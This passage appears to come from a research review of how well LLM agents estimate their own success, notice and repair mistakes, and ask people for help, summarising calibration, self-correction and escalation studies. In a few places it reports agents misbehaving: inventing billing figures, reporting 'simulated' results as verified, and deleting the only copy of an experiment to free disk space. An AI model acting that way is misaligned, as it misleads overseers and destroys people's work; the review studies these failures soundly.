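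The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the attempts and then fell below where it had started. Barkan and colleagues explain that the models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to complete, which separated these tasks from the rest. Then their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail, and the separation shrank. Several of the models recovered when asked to reflect on their submitted answer. By the end of the attempt, four of the ten models discriminated significantly better than they had after the first call. Models with a reasoning budget did no better than those without one.

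It isn't clear why confidence fell in one study and rose in the other. Fixing an error may raise an agent's confidence because it has just made progress, while a judge reading an unfinished record may be less confident because of the work that remains. The prompts may also have contributed, since Kaddour and colleagues told the judge to consider signs of confusion. The studies also used different models and tasks.

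In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on web research questions that took an average of 14 to 32 steps. The agent stated its confidence at every step. At the final step, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC was only 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. Combining stated confidence with measures based on word probabilities didn't help.

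Their explanation is that agents keep changing direction. In one example, the agent has to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It tries one combination of clues after another, and its confidence falls from 70% to 55%. Then it opens a page about Francis Bartels, and its confidence climbs to 95%. The earlier confidence levels applied to searches it later abandoned. On the hardest English-language questions, 87% of attempts contained at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5. Before the last change, confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome, but the relationship grew steadily stronger over the five steps after it.

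An AUROC of 0.85 at the end is far higher than any coding judge achieved. One likely reason is that a research agent can check a candidate answer against every clue in the question, whereas the coding judges had to assess a patch without running it.

### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models become more careful about accepting a kind of job after repeatedly failing at it, as people usually do. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model saw all its earlier results, stated its chance of success, and accepted or declined. Half the tasks came from a set that every model had solved and half from a set that every model had failed. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents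 per contract offered.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned quickly. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, the ideal rate, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost nothing. Most models fell in between, and all of them still estimated their average chance of success at above 50% after repeated failures.

Sonnet's AUROC did not improve over the nine contracts, so it had not become better at telling which tasks it could do. Its estimates already helped distinguish them to some extent, and it learned from experience to require a higher estimated chance of success before accepting. An agent with inflated estimates can therefore earn more without judging its own ability any better, as long as it ranks tasks reasonably well.

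The models' choices mostly followed from their estimates. Barkan and colleagues found that each model came close to using a fixed cut-off, accepting contracts above it and declining those below, though the cut-off could depend on how much money the model had made so far. From these cut-offs they worked out how much the model valued each extra dollar. If $w$ is the model's current profit, $u(w)$ the value it attaches to that profit, and $p_w$ its cut-off, then at the cut-off it should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

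$$p_w\,u(w+1) + (1-p_w)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

A model that only maximized average profit would have a cut-off of 50%. With a cut-off of 60%, the equation implies that the next dollar is worth only two thirds as much to the model as the last one, so the model is averse to risk, as all the models were.

Barkan and colleagues also count it as a sign of rationality that every model valued more money over less, but this follows from their equation, which gives each extra dollar a positive value whenever the cut-offs lie strictly between 0 and 1. The evidence for rationality is that the models kept to their cut-offs. They may have done so simply because they wrote the estimate and the decision one straight after the other in a single line, and the prompt told them to decline any contract they weren't confident about. The experiment shows that a model's choice usually agrees with the number it has just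 written. It would be stronger evidence if the number predicted choices the model made without writing it down.

### Newer models

In a separate test on 1,140 short Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence shrank with each more capable Claude model, but they found no trend among the GPT and Llama models. Studies from the autumn of 2026 suggest that overconfidence is still common, though no longer universal.

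| Task | Model | Average stated chance | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conjectures in geometric analysis | A frontier model | 62% | 10% |
| Forecasting returns better than a benchmark | Opus | 59% | 41% |
| Forecasting returns better than a benchmark | Sol | 69% | 48% |
| Forecasting returns better than a benchmark | Terra | 66% | 35% |
| Command-line tasks | GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% |
| Command-line tasks | Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% |
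| Command-line tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% |

The first row comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), in which a model estimated its chances on 87 unsolved problems and then solved nine. It gave none of them less than 50%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The order of its estimates was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved two of the 42 problems it rated below 60% and three of the eight it rated in the eighties. A mathematician could use this ranking to allocate computing time while ignoring the probabilities themselves.

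The forecasting results in *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) cover only runs in which an agent concluded that its forecasting model would win. In those runs, the agent's stated chance of winning added almost no information beyond its yes-or-no conclusion.

The figures for command-line tasks are the most precise, because Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) ran every task 32 times per model in *Blind Spots*. The models estimated their chances of success before taking any action. On a harder benchmark, their estimates fell by less than their success rates did, so all three models became a little more overconfident.

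Some recent Claude models are underconfident. *AgentTime* (2026) asked coding agents to predict their scores on hidden tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted scores in the mid-90s for some runs that earned less than 50%. Opus 5 usually rated itself more than 10 points too low. In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed small research experiments and forecast a specified result. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and two other models gave probabilities that were too high, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. Forecasting an experiment is a different skill from forecasting one's own success, but automatically lowering every agent's confidence would make some current models' estimates worse.

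Models still have difficulty judging whether finished code is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, whether an implementation was correct, without telling them who had written it. The models were right 53% of the time, which is close to guessing, even though they are much better at programming than the models in Kaddour and colleagues' study, which came out nine months earlier.

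### Estimating success from the record of an attempt

If an agent's own numbers are unreliable, a separate program might produce better ones from the record of the attempt. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, built such a program, called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). It starts from the probabilities that the model gave to its own words at every step and summarises them in 48 numbers, which belong to four families:

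- how confidence changes from one step to the next
- how stable it is within a step
- how confident the model was at the first and last steps
- how long the attempt was, in steps and words

HTC then converts a weighted sum of these features into a probability, using the same formula as a linear probe. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because labelled attempts are expensive. Larger neural networks trained on 100 to 400 attempts had higher errors and gave less consistent results. One version of HTC also drops the features that contribute little.

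The table compares this reduced version with simpler methods on two sets of difficult questions, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The agents could write and run code to answer them.

| Method | ECE, GPQA | AUROC, GPQA | ECE, HLE | AUROC, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Word probabilities at the last step | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| The same, rescaled | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
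| HTC, reduced version | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

Rescaling the last step's probabilities cut calibration error on GPQA by two thirds but did not change discrimination. HTC improved both. On HLE, HTC had very low calibration error but modest discrimination, so it seems to have learned mainly that the agent rarely succeeds there.

The most useful features varied by task. On GPQA, which involves long chains of reasoning, the first and last steps carried most of the information. On SimpleQA, which asks factual questions, the weights were spread more evenly. Across all eight datasets, the most useful feature most often concerned the first or last step.

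A program trained on one kind of task works on another only if the tasks are similar. Trained on SimpleQA, HTC did slightly better on HotpotQA than a version trained on HotpotQA itself. On GPQA, the SimpleQA version's calibration error was 0.304, three times that of the version trained on GPQA. When HTC was trained on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and applied to HLE, its AUROC was 0.645, as good as after training on HLE, but its calibration error was 0.504 instead of 0.031. It could still rank attempts, but its estimates didn't account for how much rarer success was on HLE. A few results from the new task might be enough to correct the estimates.

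Zhang and colleagues also trained HTC on seven datasets together and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Its calibration error was 0.118, lower than the 0.142 of a version trained on GAIA, but the GAIA-trained version was better at telling successes from failures (0.686 against 0.647). Most of the eight datasets consist of questions that the agent answers with the help of a tool, so HTC has been tested little on tasks where an agent changes its environment. It usually did worse than the probe developed by Mammen and colleagues on their command-line and database tasks. HTC also needs the probabilities of the model's words, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

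### Rewarding honest estimates

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the agent to give better estimates itself. At each step, the agent writes an action and a confidence $c$ that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, the outcome $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and every step earns the reward

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

This is the Brier score turned upside down, so that higher is better. It favours honesty. If the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is

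$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

The agent's report affects only the last term, which is zero when $c = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.3. An agent that reports 0.3 gets a reward of 0.51 when it succeeds and 0.91 when it fails, an average of 0.79. If it reports 0.8 to look capable, it gets 0.96 when it succeeds and 0.36 when it fails, an average of 0.54.

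Many similar rewards don't have this property. With $r = 1 - |c - Y|$, an agent with a 0.3 chance of success earns 0.58 on average by reporting 0.3 and 0.70 by reporting 0, so it would learn to exaggerate its doubts. A reward that depends only on success gives the agent no reason to report one confidence level over another.

Earlier training of this kind rewarded confidence in a single answer or the current step. Hathidara uses the final outcome instead because many actions can be reasonable at a given step.

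The first experiments used recorded attempts by Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, another text game. They were offline, so the model learned from the recordings and never acted on its own outputs. The table shows AUROC on new recordings, with every step counted separately. The last column is for a predictor given only the number of steps so far and the length of the model's output.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and length only |
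|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

The 10% of steps with the highest confidence came from successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step. But in two of the three environments, the predictor that ignored the agent's confidence predicted success better. After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that step number and length could explain, the AUROC was 0.626 for ALFWorld, 0.677 for TextWorld and 0.811 for WebShop, so training had also added information about success that those two factors didn't explain. The WebShop figure is based on only about 20 successful steps.

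The choice of reward for the estimates made little difference to these scores. On WebShop, six kinds of reward, including the one based on $|c - Y|$, gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, while training on the task reward alone gave 0.559. However, AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it doesn't measure the Brier reward's intended advantage, which is to make the estimates match actual success rates.

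In the second set of experiments, the agent learned online from its own attempts in ALFWorld. It attempted each training task six times and learned through GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. Each step received credit based on whether its attempt did better than the other five and whether its confidence received a higher reward than the group's average. Hathidara trained four versions with slightly different rewards and a control that was rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format.

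The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks, so its performance didn't get worse. But Hathidara points out that much of the improvement comes from learning how rare success is. Failed attempts last longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always answered 5.7% would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the four trained versions scored between 0.044 and 0.054. The gain over a constant answer was slightly larger in the first three steps, where the trained versions scored 0.137 to 0.157 and a constant answer would score 0.161.

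Part of the remaining error is probably the work of the reward. To stop the agent from answering 0 or 1 every time, Hathidara added a small bonus for moderate answers, $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$, in two of the versions. In the version that otherwise uses the plain Brier reward, the best report is then no longer $p$ but

$$c = \frac{p + 0.2}{1.4}$$

The bonus biased the agent's reports slightly toward 50%. When its true chance of success is 0.3, it earns the most reward on average by reporting 0.36. With success as rare as it was here, the formula gives an average report of about 18%, and this version's average was 16%. Every online version that used the Brier reward also had some bonus, so the experiments don't show how much the bonus worsens calibration.

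### Difficulty, position and foresight

A confidence score can separate successes from failures for three reasons. The agent may recognise that the task is easy. The score may be higher early in an attempt, when many attempts that will succeed are still running, than late, when most of the remaining ones will fail. Or the agent may recognise that this particular attempt is going well. Hathidara measured these effects separately by restricting which steps AUROC compares.

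| Comparison | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Any two steps, first three steps only | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Average confidence per task, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Attempts at the same task, at the same step | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

Over all steps, a rule that uses only a step's position, scoring earlier steps higher, outperformed the agent's confidence. The rule reached 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the untrained agent's confidence and at most 0.799 for the trained versions'. A study that reported only the overall figure could therefore mistake the effect of position for self-awareness. Hathidara concentrates on the first three steps because the rule does no better than chance there.

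There, all four versions improved in the unrestricted comparison. The gain came mainly from recognising which tasks the agent would fail, and doing so sooner. Before training, the agent's estimate at the first step carried little information, and it was exactly 50% for every task when the agent always chose its most probable output. After training, the first estimate already reflected the task's difficulty, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70.

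Training did not measurably improve the agent's foresight about a particular attempt. Hathidara had chosen in advance to use the comparison between attempts at the same task as the main test, and no version passed it. The test was not strong, because few tasks had both successful and failed attempts, and comparisons before and after training used only 7 to 13 tasks. The agent already had some foresight before training, since its score of 0.633 with task and step held fixed is clearly above chance.

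The training method may make this result more likely. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward doesn't distinguish between them and lowers the agent's confidence at every step, so the agent learns about the task rather than the individual attempt. Hathidara suggests that better foresight would need training signals that contrast attempts at the same task.

In TextWorld, online training seemed to improve foresight in the first three steps by 0.07 on the tasks available for comparison. I would put little weight on this, because over all suitable tasks the trained agent scored 0.506, barely different from chance, and the control rewarded only for its format scored 0.517. All the online results also come from one training run per version, mostly with a 7-billion-parameter model.

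These findings agree with those of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, whose early predictions were also close to chance within a single task.

### Does the agent know more than an outsider would?

An agent may be able to predict which tasks it will fail without knowing anything specific to itself. Some tasks are hard for every model, and Hathidara's comparison between tasks doesn't separate these from tasks that are hard for this model in particular. Barkan and colleagues' contracts have the same limitation, because either all the models or none of them could do each task. A model could have earned the maximum profit by judging well how hard programming tasks are, without knowing which model it was.

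On one task from Suvarna and colleagues, two models' predictions fitted their own abilities. Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. On another task, both predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. The average results look more like those on the second task. On the easier benchmark, the three models' success rates ranged from 42% to 73%, but their average predictions ranged only from 77% to 86%, and the weakest model was more confident than the middle one.

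A direct test is whether an agent predicts better than an outsider given the same information. In *rTaste*, the outsider was another model that saw the source paper and the agent's written plans. The agent had also done its own reading and searching, but its forecasts were not measurably better (the Brier scores differed by 0.006, within the margin of error). *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave in various tests. When models were given records of their own past behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records, reached 0.28. Models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's.

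Neither study measured success on the agent's own tasks, and earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues did find that models predicted their own correct answers slightly better than those of another model. Any such advantage seems small. An outsider with a good record of an agent's past successes and failures may well predict its next result better than the agent can.

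## Can an agent notice and correct its own mistakes midway?

An agent that has made a mistake may be able to find and undo it during the attempt, so it doesn't have to give up when its chance of success is low. This takes four steps: detecting that something is wrong, locating the error, choosing a repair, and checking that the repair worked. Researchers disagree about which step fails most often.

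### One wrong click

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent filling in a search form on the Delta Air Lines website. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there.

The agent detected the problem at step 5 but had to trace it back to step 3, because the text it typed at step 4 was correct. An agent that blamed the text might have typed "Seattle" into the address bar instead. To fix the mistake, the agent had to reopen Delta's page, which it did at step 8, and resume the search. It still had to check that the departure field contained "SEA". Duan and colleagues applied a similar standard, counting an error as corrected only when later evidence in the recording confirmed the correction.

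An agent that writes KnowSelf's Reflection token hasn't acted yet, so it can correct a mistake more easily than the Delta agent, which had to return to where it had been.

### Correction with and without an outside signal

An error message or failed test alerts an agent to a problem and may help it find the cause, but the agent may well fail to correct it. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) studied agents whose models produced malformed tool calls because of hardware faults. The agents still completed the task in 3.3% to 25.9% of these cases. Some noticed that the change they wanted hadn't happened, and others compared their call with the format the tool required.

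Without an outside signal, an agent has only its own reasoning to help it notice a mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 recorded attempts at software, command-line and science tasks. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake only about one time in seven.

Early work on self-correction relied on outside signals more than its name suggests. In Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023), the agent learns from an outside signal that it failed, writes its own notes on what went wrong, and starts the task again, so it has nothing to undo. Huang, Chen and colleagues removed the outside signal in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), asking models to review their answers to reasoning problems without telling them whether the answers were right. The models could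 not reliably improve their answers, and accuracy sometimes fell.

Developers have since begun to train models to correct themselves. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a move from prompting models to reflect to training that builds reflection into their parameters. This training has weakened Huang and colleagues' conclusion, at least for problems that a model solves in text.

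### The self-correction blind spot

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it can't recognise the error, or because it doesn't reconsider what it has written. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continued. In one example, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but ended its answer without comment when the same statement appeared as its own.

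Tsui measures the difference as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ is the share of problems the model gets right after an error in its own answer, and $A_{\text{user}}$ is the share it gets right when the user makes that error. A value of 0 means that the source of the error makes no difference, and a value of 1 means that the model never recovers from the error in its own answer. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%.

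The models were often able to correct the error but didn't. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning sets examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while two sets written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets reduced its blind spot on school maths problems from 0.97 to 0.35. Its accuracy after its own errors rose to 36.3%, compared with 55.6% after the user's errors. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

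The 64.5% figure is weak evidence of how often models overlook errors in ordinary use, because Tsui inserted the errors. Tsui also showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, but presented these as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to correct many of the rest.

The experiment used text problems, so it is unclear whether its findings apply to agents. An agent's past actions usually appear in its context as its own words, while tool results come from outside. If agents have the same blind spot, they would react more readily to an error message than to a flaw in their own plans.

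### How often do agents recover?

Duan and colleagues found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recordings of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. In 172 of the 725 corrected cases, the agent corrected the error without any identifiable point at which it noticed it. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new, then choose the right product.

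Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they corrected every error, but only 18.0% of those in which they corrected some, about the same as the 20.6% for tasks in which they corrected none. These figures don't prove that correction caused the successes, because easier tasks probably have both higher success rates and errors that are easier to correct. After correcting one error, agents corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of other errors. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agents learned from the first correction, but some types of error may just be easier to fix.

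Rahman and colleagues report a lower recovery rate, with agents going on to complete the task after the first mistake in 30.5% of attempts. Duan and colleagues count a correction even if the task later fails, whereas Rahman and colleagues require the task to succeed. Rahman and colleagues also count a step as a mistake only if it leads away from any path that could still solve the task, so typing into the wrong box might not qualify.

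Mistakes also tended to follow other mistakes. In software tasks, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. As with the errors in ALFWorld, differences in difficulty probably explain some of this. In 84.1% of failed software and command-line attempts, the last step looked correct on its own, so an agent that checked only its latest action would have found nothing wrong.

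### Finding the step where it went wrong

One way to locate an error is to score every step. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, compared this with giving the whole response a single score. They used school maths problems solved with a calculator in about five steps, and conversations about a text that averaged 13.5 questions.

When each step has its own confidence score, one low score is enough to flag the whole response. For example, if five steps score 0.95, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.85, the average of 0.76 looks acceptable, but the 0.3 suggests a problem at the third step. The table shows AUROC for detecting errors.

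| Source of the score | Maths, whole response | Maths, each step | Conversation, whole response | Conversation, each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Model trained to score answers | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |

Scoring each step helped the trained model on both tasks, but it made GPT-4.1-mini much worse at maths. The agent's own confidence was close to chance on maths either way. To catch 90% of the errors in maths, the trained model still had to flag 31% of the correct cases.

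Scoring each step also exposed faulty reasoning behind correct answers. In 60 of 879 maths problems, the agent reached the right answer through at least one wrong step. The trained model caught 60% of these cases when it scored each step and 37% when it scored the whole response.

Knowing that a response contains an error is easier than finding where the error began. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to read long recordings of agents' attempts and name the first wrong step. The best score was 26.8% for software tasks and 32.3% for command-line tasks, even though the models could see the whole attempt and its consequences, which an agent midway can't. A model with only 4 billion parameters located errors better than these much larger models after the researchers trained it on labelled steps. Locating errors therefore seems to be a skill that models can learn from suitable examples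 but don't get from general ability alone.

### When the evidence is a disappointing score

An agent can't always tell from an outside signal whether anything is wrong. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), agents try to improve on the methods in five recent AI papers. Each agent gets the data, the existing methods and their scores, but not the paper's new method. It can run a grading program at any time. A low score might mean the idea is bad, the code has a bug, or the experiment needs more time, and the agent has to work out which.

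An agent based on GPT-5 beat the existing methods in only one of 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Its progress levelled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues list overconfidence in weak hypotheses among its recurring failures. An overconfident agent can treat a poor result as a step towards success and keep refining an idea it should drop. The agent had the scores it needed to judge the idea, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain the mistake.

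The agent was overconfident, but it was also impatient, managed its time badly and ran into the limit on how much text it could process, so the success rate can't show how much damage overconfidence did. In its one successful attempt, the agent did better than the paper's own method.

### Do agents fail to notice mistakes or fail to repair them?

Rahman and colleagues found that agents doing software tasks overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks. In command-line tasks, agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since software tests can expose an error and confirm a repair. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in difficulty. A language model judged whether each agent had noticed its mistake by reading the agent's written reasoning, so a mistake fixed without comment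 would count as unnoticed.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a language model examined 95 failed attempts by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the attempt ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent remarked that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. This looks like a failure to notice the error, but even when an agent or a tool flagged a problem, as happened in 31% of the attempts, no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief. Because the study includes only failures, it can't show how often agents notice and repair their mistakes.

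An experiment can separate the steps by helping the agent with one of them. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 619 failed attempts by six computer-use agents. They identified the decisive mistake in each attempt, removed unrelated earlier ones, and restarted the agent at the decisive mistake or up to 25 steps later, which gave 2,250 starting points. The table shows how often five of the agents, when given no hint, noticed a problem and how often they completed the task.

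| Agent | Noticed a problem | Recovered, 0 steps later | 10 steps later | 20 steps later | 25 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.7% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.1% | 29.4% | 21.7% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 30.9% | 17.0% | 10.3% | 6.3% | 0% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 28.1% | 7.4% | 4.6% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.8% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5's main problem seems to be that it doesn't notice its mistakes. It noticed something wrong in 26 of its 69 cases and recovered in 15. If it noticed the mistake every time it recovered, it overlooked the mistake in 43 of its 54 failures. EvoCUA had more trouble with the steps after noticing, since it failed in at least 84% of the cases where it noticed a mistake.

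The hints suggest a different answer. Hu and colleagues ran each case again after telling the agent that it had made an error, and once more after also telling it where the error was and what kind of error it was. If $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the recovery rates with no hint, the general warning and the full hint, the share of the improvement that came from the warning alone is

$$\frac{R_1 - R_0}{R_2 - R_0}$$

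This share was 34.7%, so an agent that knows only that something is wrong gains about a third as much as one that also knows where. But the full hint may help the agent repair the error as well as locate it, because the type of error can suggest a fix. Even with help, the strongest models failed to repair the error in more than half of the cases.

Agents had more trouble locating a mistake the further back it was. They could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so a mistake from 25 steps earlier was out of view. In one task, an agent skipped seven real billing records at step 14, invented the charges, and then put the false figures in a saved memo and a draft post. Correcting only the post would leave the memo wrong, and the agent would have to return to the billing records to find the true figures. In 67% of attempts that involved several applications, agents never went back to the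 one where the error began. The zeros in the table are less certain for GPT-5.5 and Claude, which had few cases at the greatest distances.

I think this is the best evidence on the question because Hu and colleagues changed what the agent knew while keeping its situation the same. It suggests that locating a mistake is a neglected obstacle between noticing it and correcting it. But all the cases came from attempts that had already failed, so they probably overrepresent mistakes that are hard for agents to correct.

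Some failures may also be impossible to repair by the time an agent notices them. In tests reported in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the share of failures that could be repaired ranged from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% for telecom support, though the coding result depended heavily on how the researchers defined a repair. *PIVOT* (2026) found that 18 of 20 travel-planning failures had become impossible to fix before the last step.

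### Repairs that disturb correct work

A repair can also spoil steps that were right. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) studies this with plans that divide a task into parallel parts. Models were given a faulty plan and the tool results so far, and asked to diagnose the problem and revise the plan. The test has 10,626 cases, some from real attempts and some with inserted errors.

All 17 model configurations scored higher on diagnosis than on replanning. On the simpler cases, GPT-5.2 scored 81.8 out of 100 for diagnosis and 41.2 for replanning, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.9 and 55.2. This suggests that repair is harder than diagnosis, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the replanning score includes efficiency. About nine in ten of the revised plans still led to success, though many of those were inefficient.

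The replanning score also covers whether a model changed only what it needed to. In a sample of 400 cases, human graders gave an average of 0.45 out of 1 for this, and 0.24 for fixing the related faulty steps along with the obvious one. So models tended to change too much in some places and too little in others. The grades don't measure how often an unnecessary change turned a correct step into a wrong one, which would be a better measure of harm.

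Rahman and colleagues found more serious damage. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then completed its task, so the final score recorded only a success. Checking a repair only by whether the agent can continue would miss this kind of harm.

*Sentry* (2026) is a monitor that works alongside an agent and checks for mistakes as a separate step. If it finds a badly formed command, it prompts the agent for a corrected one and checks that immediately. If the agent is stuck or has made an unsupported claim, Sentry gives advice, which it saves for future use only after confirming that the agent has recovered.

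### Training agents to revise midway

Agents usually learn from successful attempts, which contain few mistakes to correct. In *Agent-R*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) created examples of mistakes being corrected by having an agent explore several continuations from the same point. When one continuation failed, the agent identified the first error it could recognise. The researchers then joined the failed attempt up to that error with a successful continuation from the same starting point, and trained the agent on the result. They repeated the process as the agent improved. In three environments, the trained agent did 5.59% better than the comparison methods.

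Revising early matters because an agent that waits until the end may no longer be able to save the attempt. But joining two histories can leave out the steps needed to undo a mistake. Suppose the agent starts one continuation by picking up a tomato and the other by picking up a potato. Its hands were empty when the second began, so the joined record could omit putting the tomato down.

*Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) instead uses a stronger model to point out wrong actions while the agent works, and keeps the attempts that recover and succeed. Each correction therefore responds to the situation the mistake actually created. The stronger model can flag errors that the agent wouldn't recognise, but the agent depends on that model's judgement.

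Hu and colleagues tested whether recovery needs its own training. They linked short computer tasks so that an early error would affect later work, and gave a model increasingly detailed hints until it produced a repair that passed their checks. They then removed the hints and trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the records. Its recovery rate rose from 0.35% to about 10.3%, and it noticed problems 12.1 percentage points more often. Its success rate on ordinary tasks also rose, from 9.2% to 24.5%.

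Training the same model on more successful attempts raised ordinary success to 13.8% but left recovery at 0.35%, so better performance on clean tasks doesn't automatically bring better recovery. The specially trained model recovered from more of Kimi-K3's failures than Kimi-K3 did (14.9% against 12.0%), although Kimi-K3 was much better at ordinary tasks. The improvement was limited to mistakes up to 15 steps back. An agent that can no longer see the evidence of an older mistake may need a better record of its past actions more than further training.

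## Do agents know when to ask a person or stop?

An agent can't solve some problems by rethinking or looking something up, because only a person knows the missing information. Suppose a manager asks an agent to count the "quick" pit stops in a motor-racing database but doesn't say how quick. The agent has to guess what the manager meant or ask. Handing the question to a person is called escalation.

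An agent can easily overlook a gap in its instructions. If it takes "quick" to mean under three seconds, it gets a plausible answer and no error message. A gap may also appear only partway through the task, for example when the agent opens a school database and finds seven columns that could each hold the "overall" rating. As with tool calls, the agent should weigh the benefits of asking against the drawbacks, but asking also takes up the scarce attention of a person who may be busy with other things.

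### HiL-Bench

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, took 300 tasks that leading models can usually solve and removed or confused some of the information. Half are software problems from SWE-Bench Pro, and half require a database query in the language SQL. Each task contains three to five "blockers", of three types:

- Missing information (42%), such as the time limit for a quick pit stop.
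- Ambiguous requests (36%), such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", which different users would draw differently.
- Contradictions (22%), such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

The people who wrote the blockers rejected any that an agent could resolve by searching or by guessing a common default. They kept a task only if models almost never passed it without asking and at least one model passed close to 90% of the time when given all the information it needed.

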